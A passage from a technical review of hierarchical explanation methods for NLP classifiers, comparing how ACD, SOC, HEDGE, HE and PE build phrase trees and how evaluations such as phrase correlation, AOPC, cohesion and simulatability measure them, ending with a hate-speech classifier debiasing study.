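Merging the strongest pair and splitting at the weakest point can produce different trees. With absolute values, merging neighbours in "not very good" groups "very good", while splitting groups "not very". Either cut separates "not" from "good", so both include the large negative interaction between those words. Cutting before "good" also includes the positive interaction between "very" and "good", which cancels part of the negative one. This brings the total closer to zero, so the splitting rule cuts there.

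In the appendix to *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, merging and splitting gave different trees for one LSTM. Accumulating errors in the interaction scores may partly explain the difference, but the two approaches can disagree even when every score is exact.

This can also happen with signed values once there are four words. Suppose the second and third words have an interaction of +1, the first and third have −2, the second and fourth have −2, and no other words interact. Merging neighbours joins the second and third words first. Splitting separates those same two words first, because the cut between them has a value of 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, while the other two cuts each have a value of −2. Both trees are calculated correctly, and the choice between them depends on whether the reader cares more about the pair itself or about everything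 on either side of the cut.

### Two trees for one BERT model

The same thing happens with real classifiers. Chen and colleagues compare PE with HE on a BERT model and a negative review. The review begins "Just another combination of bad animation" and ends by complaining that the film lacks "the slightest bit of wit or charm". PE first joins "slightest" with "wit", while HE first joins "combination" with "animation". Both then add "lacking".

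Both methods start from occlusion scores, so their trees differ mainly because of the grouping rule. HE ranks pairs by interaction, while PE ranks them by joint contribution and learned distances.

Chen and colleagues conclude from this example that PE finds the combinations most relevant to the label at an earlier step. "Slightest wit" makes more sense to a reader than "combination animation", but, as with the TREC question, that may be due to PE's projections. The example can't show which tree better describes BERT, because that requires separately measuring which of the two pairs interacts more strongly inside the model.

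### The design choices side by side

The methods differ in several ways at once. "Density ratio" in this table refers to the interaction trees of Zhang and colleagues. The last column gives the approximate number of model runs for a 19-word sentence.

| Method | Surrounding words | Building the tree | Ranking | Groups | Needs network internals | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | Kept | Merging, one word at a time | Signed change in score | Adjacent | Yes | At most 190 |
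| SOC | Sampled nearby | Borrowed tree | None of its own | Adjacent | No | 1,440 |
| SCD | Sampled nearby | Borrowed tree | None of its own | Adjacent | Yes | 760 |
| HEDGE | Masked, except up to two neighbouring phrases | Splitting | Signed interaction | Adjacent | No | At most 2,700 |
| Density ratio | Masked in random combinations | Merging | Absolute interaction, relative to other effects | Adjacent | No | 19,000 for single words alone |
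| HE with occlusion | Kept | Merging | Absolute interaction | Any | No | 344 |
| PE | Kept | Merging | Signed joint contribution, plus learned distances | Any | Yes, word vectors | 170 for the word pairs |

The run counts only roughly indicate how much computation each method needs. The counts for ACD are of decomposition passes, those for SCD combine 20 ordinary runs and one decomposition for each phrase, and those for HE assume that outputs are stored. The counts exclude the training that PE, SOC and SCD need beforehand.

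SOC and SCD have no grouping rule. Where Jin and colleagues used SST's parse trees, a phrase's position comes from the parse, so it is not evidence about the network.

Comparing two methods from the table rarely isolates the effect of one choice. Experiments that change one thing at a time, such as the ablation by Ju and colleagues, are better evidence.

### What a node's position can tell a reader

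All three trees for "not very good" are correct descriptions of the same classifier. The table gives the interaction at each join, calculated as the joined group's logit minus the logits of its two parts:

| First group | Interaction in the first group | Interaction at the top |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | +0.9 | −3.5 |
| "not very" | −0.1 | −2.5 |
| "not … good" | −3.0 | +0.4 |

Each row adds up to −2.6, the difference between the full logit of −1.0 and the sum of the three words' separate logits, 1.6. The trees divide this total among different phrases, so each shows an interaction that the others don't. The first shows that "very" strengthens "good". The second groups "not very" because of its rule, even though the two words barely interact. The third shows that "very" softens "not good", raising the logit from −1.5 to −1.0, although "very" adds only 0.1 by itself.

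A phrase's position in the tree is weaker evidence about the classifier than its score and interaction. The logit for "very good" is 3.0 whether or not a tree includes the phrase, and anyone with access to the classifier can check it. But whether a tree groups "very good" before adding "not" depends on the classifier, the grouping rule and sometimes the class. A phrase's absence from the tree is even weaker evidence. The tree that begins with "not very" has no node for "very good", but the classifier still combines those two words.

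Scores and interactions also depend on choices, which is why "very" and "good" have three values (+0.9, +0.5 and +0.7). But each value measures something definite, such as how the words interact when "not" is present. Ju and colleagues accept that different scoring methods will give different trees, and consider this more reasonable than forcing one tree on all of them, because the scores have different meanings. This is a fair defence of HE, but it means a reader needs to know both the scoring method and the grouping rule to interpret the tree.

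A phrase's position in the tree can still be informative when the grouping rule suits the interactions, as the density ratio's results on the Boolean functions suggest. For an unfamiliar classifier, the tree is best used to find phrases worth testing. If two phrases seem to interact, running the model four times is enough to check this in one context, with both phrases, with each one alone and with neither. When comparing two classifiers, it is safer to score the same phrases for the same class in both, because their trees might differ due to a small change in logits or a different predicted class.

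## What the evaluations measure

Researchers have no correct explanation of a BERT prediction to compare a tree with, so they test phrase scores and trees indirectly. Some compare the scores with people's ratings, some alter the text, and some use networks whose rules they already know. The best method can differ from test to test because the tests measure different things.

### From human ratings to the model's computation

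The phrase correlation compares a method's scores with SST's human ratings. Treating a high correlation as a sign of faithfulness takes an argument like this:

1. People rate "not bad" as mildly positive.
2. The classifier labels most sentences correctly, so it probably treats phrases much as people do.
3. A faithful method should therefore also give "not bad" a positive score.
4. If one method agrees with people more than another does, it is probably more faithful.

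The main weakness of the phrase correlation is that it assumes an accurate classifier treats phrases as people do. The LSTM that Arras and colleagues trained on SST classified most pairs of a negator and a negative word as negative. A faithful score for "not bad" in that network would therefore be negative, but it would count as an error in the phrase correlation.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues, who later developed HE, give a more extreme example in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021). They trained BERT on RACE, a dataset in which a model reads a document and chooses one of several answers to a question. It reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced the questions with empty text, the model kept its original answer 64.0% of the time, usually with little loss of confidence. Human annotators would mark the question as essential because people need it to answer, but a faithful explanation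 of this model would often give it a low score.

They accept that agreement with people is still some evidence. Methods such as occlusion don't use the human ratings, so any resemblance between their explanations and those ratings probably comes from the classifier.

Another defence is that researchers compare all the methods on the same classifier. If BERT misreads "not bad", every faithful method loses the same amount, and the ranking should survive. An invented example shows where this defence fails. The classifier misreads "not bad", one method reports this correctly, and the other gives the score a person would expect:

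| Phrase | Human rating | Faithful method | Unfaithful method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| "bad" | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| "not good" | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| "not bad" | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Both methods explain the same classifier, and the unfaithful one wins. To see when this can happen, write $m$ for the score a perfectly faithful method would give, $e$ for a method's error and $h$ for the human rating. The correlation is

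$$\text{corr}(m+e,\,h) = \frac{\text{cov}(m,h) + \text{cov}(e,h)}{\text{sd}(m+e)\,\text{sd}(h)}.$$

If the errors are random noise, $\text{cov}(e,h)$ is zero and they only increase the denominator. The less noisy method then gets the higher correlation, as the defence requires. But if a method's errors are positively correlated with the human ratings, $\text{cov}(e,h)$ is positive and can raise the correlation. Methods that ignore context may have such errors, because the SST raters saw each phrase without its sentence.

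Experiments on other data suggest that faithfulness and plausibility do conflict. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares scores for single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. The classifiers, BERT and the related model BART, compared two texts for inference or fact checking. Shapley-based scores were among the best at finding words whose removal changed the prediction, but their scores for interactions between words or phrases agreed least with human annotations. Sun and colleagues conclude that the most faithful explanations may seem less plausible to people.

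The phrase correlation also does not measure how well a method builds trees. The phrases come from SST's parse trees, so two methods with the same scoring rule get the same result even if one groups words sensibly and the other groups them at random.

### Removing words

AOPC avoids human opinion, but it reduces a tree to an order for removing words. The size of the scores doesn't matter if the order stays the same, and neither do the scores of words ranked too low to be removed. A method could therefore give "good" in a negative review a score of −0.1 or −10 without changing its AOPC.

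Ju and colleagues mainly object that AOPC is itself a way of scoring words. If the test deletes one word, the fall in probability is that word's occlusion score. Occlusion by deletion must then rank first among the methods tested, because it picks the word whose deletion lowers the probability most. The test therefore measures how closely other methods agree with occlusion, which need not be the same as faithfulness.

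When the evaluation removes more than one word, the result also depends on interactions between the words. In the earlier example, "great" and "wonderful" each have an occlusion score of only 0.02 but a joint score of 0.60. Suppose the review also contains "funny", whose removal lowers the probability by 0.03 in any context. With two words to remove, ranking by occlusion score would select "funny" and one of the other two, and the probability would fall by about 0.05. A method that groups "great" with "wonderful" could remove both, for a fall of 0.60. A useful grouping can therefore raise AOPC, but only if it changes which words are removed first.

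Ju and colleagues tested how much the ranking of methods depends on how the test alters the text. They compared occlusion and HEDGE with Marg, which scores a word by replacing it with alternatives to which BERT assigns high probability. The classifier was a BERT model with 86.4% accuracy on SST. AUC is the area under the curve of predicted probability as the test alters more words, so a lower value is better.

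| Change to the top-scored words | Measure | Occlusion | HEDGE | Marg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.466 | 0.477 |
| Deleted | AUC (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.638 | 0.588 |
| Replaced with likely words | AOPC (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.324 | 0.391 |
| Replaced with likely words | AUC (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.702 | 0.617 |

Occlusion scored best on both tests that delete words, and Marg scored best on both that replace them. HEDGE came last in all four. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing everything else with padding, so Ju and colleagues then designed a test to suit it, in which they padded the unimportant words instead of removing the important ones. HEDGE came first on that test with 0.978, compared with 0.935 for occlusion and 0.928 for Marg.

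Similarity between the method and the test doesn't explain every result, however. In both its own paper and the later experiments with HE, HEDGE beat occlusion when words were deleted. Across three comparisons on BERT and SST, HEDGE led occlusion by 0.015 and 0.021 and trailed it by 0.075. The trained models and exact settings differed between comparisons, and such changes can clearly reverse a small lead.

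Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use these tests to compare methods. That seems too strong, because AOPC does measure how well a method finds the words whose removal changes the prediction most. A result that holds for several kinds of alteration is also harder to dismiss. Ju and colleagues still used AOPC to evaluate HE the following year, but because of this problem they reported it for both deletion and padding.

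### Word order and interaction

The cohesion score tests a phrase, but it measures sensitivity to word order rather than interaction. The invented classifier for "not good" responds only to which words are present, so scattering the words changes nothing and the cohesion score is zero, although the interaction is −3.0. In another invented classifier, which adds up word scores but counts the last word double, no words interact. Moving "boring" away from the end of "the film is boring" still weakens the negative prediction, so the cohesion score is positive.

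Scattering a phrase can also break up other phrases. For example, scattering "the cast" in "the cast is not good" could produce "is not the good cast". The probability might fall because "the" separates "not" from "good", even if "the cast" had no effect on the prediction.

The cohesion score in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* tests only the highest-scored phrase in each tree. To test a whole tree, one could measure the four-term interaction at each join and compare it with the interactions of groups that the tree leaves out.

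### Conflicting verdicts on ACD

The students in Singh and colleagues' study ranked ACD above three other methods for trust. In later tests by Jin and colleagues, ACD's scoring rules had the lowest phrase correlation of any method tested on the LSTM, at 0.186. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the two teams trained different LSTMs, and the students saw trees built by ACD's own algorithm while the correlation test used phrases from a parser.

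Trust and phrase correlation can conflict even within one study. On BERT, Jin and colleagues found a much higher phrase correlation for GradSHAP than for ACD, but people ranked ACD slightly higher for trust. The difference in trust could be chance, but these results give no reason to substitute one measure for the other.

Results on the scoring rules themselves are harder to reconcile. Singh and colleagues reported that replacing the original contextual decomposition rules with ACD's made little difference on their SST model. On Jin and colleagues' LSTM, the same replacement reduced the correlation with a linear model's word weights from 0.623 to 0.250. For relation extraction, the correlation fell from 0.651 to 0.029.

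The difference may come from how Jin and colleagues adapted the rules. They describe ACD's rule for nonlinear functions as $\beta' = \sigma(\beta)$, which credits the phrase with the function's output for the phrase alone. This works for a ReLU, which turns 0 into 0. But a sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, so a phrase that contributes nothing to an LSTM gate would get credit for half opening it. If they applied the rule to the gates in this form, the low correlations would reflect the adaptation as much as ACD itself.

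### Changing the wording

Some researchers test explanations by making small changes to the input, on the assumption that similar inputs with the same prediction should have similar explanations. Singh and colleagues used a related test on images to argue that ACD's trees are robust. Ju and colleagues object that a small change to the input may change how the network reaches the same prediction.

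One experiment used a model with two parts. The first part selects about 20% of a sentence's words, and the second classifies the sentence from those words alone, so the selection shows exactly which words reached the classifier. The experiment replaced about 10% of the words in SST sentences with words of similar meaning, using a search for replacements that changed the selection but not the prediction. For 31.8% of the sentences, the search found a version whose selected words did not overlap with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word.

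An explanation that stayed the same for both versions would have been wrong. However, the search was for the worst case, and 20% of a 19-word sentence is only about four words. When a review has several informative words, many selections are equally good, so BERT's use of a whole sentence may be more stable than this result suggests.

### Networks that follow known rules

The Boolean functions that Zhang and colleagues used have known interactions, but they are not trained networks. Jumelet and Zuidema instead trained small networks to distinguish correct strings in artificial languages from strings with a small error. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on training and test data, which is good evidence that they had learned the rules. The reported results are for LSTMs with one layer and 20 hidden units, and transformers gave similar results.

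The three languages had different rules:

- **Identity:** the first two symbols must match, and the rest don't matter.
- **Brackets:** every "(" or "[" needs a matching closing bracket, and the pairs must nest correctly, as in "([])".
- **Palindromes:** the second half mirrors the first, using a separate set of symbols.

In each language, a symbol's correct partner is known. A good interaction method should assign a symbol a stronger interaction with its partner than with anything else in the string. Jumelet and Zuidema ranked each symbol's interactions from weakest (0) to strongest (1) and averaged the ranks of the correct partners. A perfect method gets an average of 1, and random interaction scores give about 0.5.

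The Shapley interaction index could be perfect or useless depending on what replaced the missing symbols:

| Replacement for missing symbols | Identity | Brackets | Palindromes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector of zeros | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Fixed substitute symbols | – | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Symbols from random correct strings | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Symbols from random incorrect strings | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
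| Symbols chosen to fit those still present | – | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For brackets, the fixed substitute is the other type of bracket, and an example shows why it works. Suppose the network outputs 1 for a correct string and 0 for an incorrect one. In "([])", changing one of the outer brackets makes the string incorrect, but changing both gives "[[]]", which is correct. Their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Changing the first two brackets gives "[(])", which is incorrect, so their interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the substitute were instead a vector of zeros, and the network output 0 for any string containing one, every pair would have an interaction of 1, and no method could identify the partners from these outputs.

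A perfect score doesn't prove that a method isolates interactions. On the bracket language with fixed substitutes, a method that measures only the effect of replacing both symbols, without subtracting their separate effects, also scored perfectly. Archipelago reached 1.00 on the identity language with symbols from incorrect strings but never exceeded 0.55 on brackets.

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable (the CoLA task). Here they had no known rules, so they used a parser to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, its parent. They kept sentences of at most 14 words, which let them calculate the index exactly. The table shows how highly each word's interaction with its parent ranked:

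| Replacement for missing words | Shapley interaction index | Effect of removing both words |
|---|---|---|
| Vector of zeros | 0.746 | 0.702 |
| Padding symbol | 0.668 | 0.757 |
| Random words, drawn separately | 0.714 | 0.518 |
| Random words, drawn jointly | 0.696 | 0.491 |

The vector of zeros did worst on the artificial languages but now gave the index its best result, so results on small networks were a poor guide to which replacement to use on a larger one. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that zeros are closer to a neutral value for RoBERTa. HEDGE combines the Shapley interaction index with padding, which was the weakest of the four options for the index here. However, HEDGE considers only neighbouring phrases, and the experiment didn't test it directly.

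Most of the scores are well above 0.5, but this doesn't show that RoBERTa follows grammar. A word's parent is often nearby, and nearby words tend to interact more, so ranking words by distance alone might also score above 0.5. Jumelet and Zuidema don't report that comparison.

They also don't show why the results differ. Results on the artificial languages may not carry over to real models, or the methods may work while RoBERTa relies less on grammatical links than expected. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because a model can partly solve CoLA without following every link, whereas the artificial languages require it to use their rules. The scores correlated only weakly (0.14) with RoBERTa's judgements of sentence acceptability, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

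### Predicting what the model will do

A useful explanation should help someone predict the classifier's behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation from counterfactual simulation. In forward simulation, someone predicts the output for a text from its explanation. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text, its prediction and its explanation, then predict the output for an altered text. HEDGE's study with Mechanical Turk workers tested forward simulation.

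Counterfactual simulation would suit trees better. A person could study the tree for "not a bad film" and predict how the classifier will label "a bad film" or "not a dull film". Evaluators could then compare these predictions with the classifier's actual outputs. A tree that shows "not" reversing the sentiment of "bad" should help more than a list of word scores.

The closest recent evidence comes from a test that used software in place of people. Sun and colleagues trained a second network, which they call an agent, to reproduce a classifier's predictions. Each agent received the text and one type of explanation, and all types used the same number of distinct words. Phrase-pair explanations helped the agent most in nine of 12 comparisons, which covered two datasets, two classifiers and three ways of calculating importance. In those nine, they raised the agent's F1 by up to 7.9 points over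 an agent without explanations.

This is encouraging for phrases as units, but the explanations were pairs of phrases from two different texts, not trees. An agent may also use an explanation differently from a person. It receives explanations for the test items too, so it could learn that pairs of opposites usually mean the classifier predicted "contradiction", and improve its predictions without learning how the classifier combines words. Sun and colleagues argue that word-based explanations don't leak the answer because they contain only words from the input, but the choice of words can still be a clue to the answer.

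*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that large language models can bypass the explanations when they stand in for people. A capable model may predict a sentiment classifier's output just by reading the review, in which case its success provides no evidence about the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same automated measures as Sun and colleagues and describes such tests as a foundation for studies with people, not a replacement for them.

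### Using phrase scores to correct a classifier

Another approach is to test the scores by using them for a practical task. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) used SOC to correct a fault in hate-speech classifiers, which often flag harmless text because it contains words such as "Muslim", "gay" or "black". These words are common in hateful posts, so a classifier can learn to flag them regardless of context.

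They fine-tuned BERT on posts from the social network Gab and, separately, on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. From the most heavily weighted words in a linear model, they chose 25 group identifiers for Gab and 10 for Stormfront. They then added a penalty to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary classification loss, $S$ is the set of identifiers, $\phi(w)$ is the SOC score of identifier $w$ in text $x$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore pushes the identifiers' scores towards zero.

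Because SOC scores are context-independent, a classifier penalized on them can still learn that a group name combined with an insult is hateful. Suppose a group name adds nothing to the hate score in most contexts but adds 3.0 next to an insult. In a post with such an insult, the name's occlusion score is 3.0 and the penalty is $9\alpha$. If only one sampled context in ten contains an insult, its SOC score is 0.3 and the penalty is just $0.09\alpha$.

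To measure false positives, Kennedy and colleagues collected *New York Times* articles containing the identifiers, 12,500 for the Gab classifier and 5,000 for the Stormfront one. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, apart from quotations. The table shows averages over ten training runs for the BERT models:

| Training | F1, Gab | False positives, Gab model | F1, Stormfront | False positives, Stormfront model |
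|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Identifiers removed from the text | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 53.8 | 4.6% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

With the stronger SOC penalty, the Gab model's accuracy on the news articles rose from 77.8% to 90.1%, while its F1 on hate speech fell by about one point. Removing the identifiers reduced false positives almost as much but lowered F1 by more than four points. The penalty's effect is better evidence for the explanations than a plausible heat map, because changing the scores during training changed how the classifier treated new text from a different source.

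It is less clear that the benefit depends on SOC. With the occlusion penalty, the classifier found slightly more of the hateful posts in the Gab test set (69.7%, up from 66.8%) but wrongly flagged more of the non-hateful posts. If the penalty discouraged it from learning hateful combinations, one would expect it to miss more hate speech. The comparison also uses only one strength for the penalty.

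Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the experiments using the original code and got weaker results for SOC. SOC with α = 0.1 raised the Gab model's F1 from 60.1 to 64.2 but reduced false positives only from 29.5% to 25.4%. Results varied by about five percentage points between runs, so the reduction could be due to chance. On Stormfront with α = 1.0, false positives rose slightly, from 8.1% to 9.1%. The occlusion penalty reduced the Gab model's false positives to 9.8% but also lowered the model's F1 to 56.5.

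Purohit and colleagues also tested both penalties on a collection of Twitter posts that was not in the original study. F1 for hate speech detection rose from 51.6 to 66.4 with SOC and to 69.1 with occlusion. Penalising a classifier's reliance on identifiers therefore seems useful, but sampling the context did not consistently improve on plain occlusion. Training with plain occlusion also took less time.

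Neither study tests an explanation tree. The penalty uses scores for single words, and the list of identifiers came from a linear model. Kennedy and colleagues used SOC's trees only to illustrate how the penalty corrected individual false positives.
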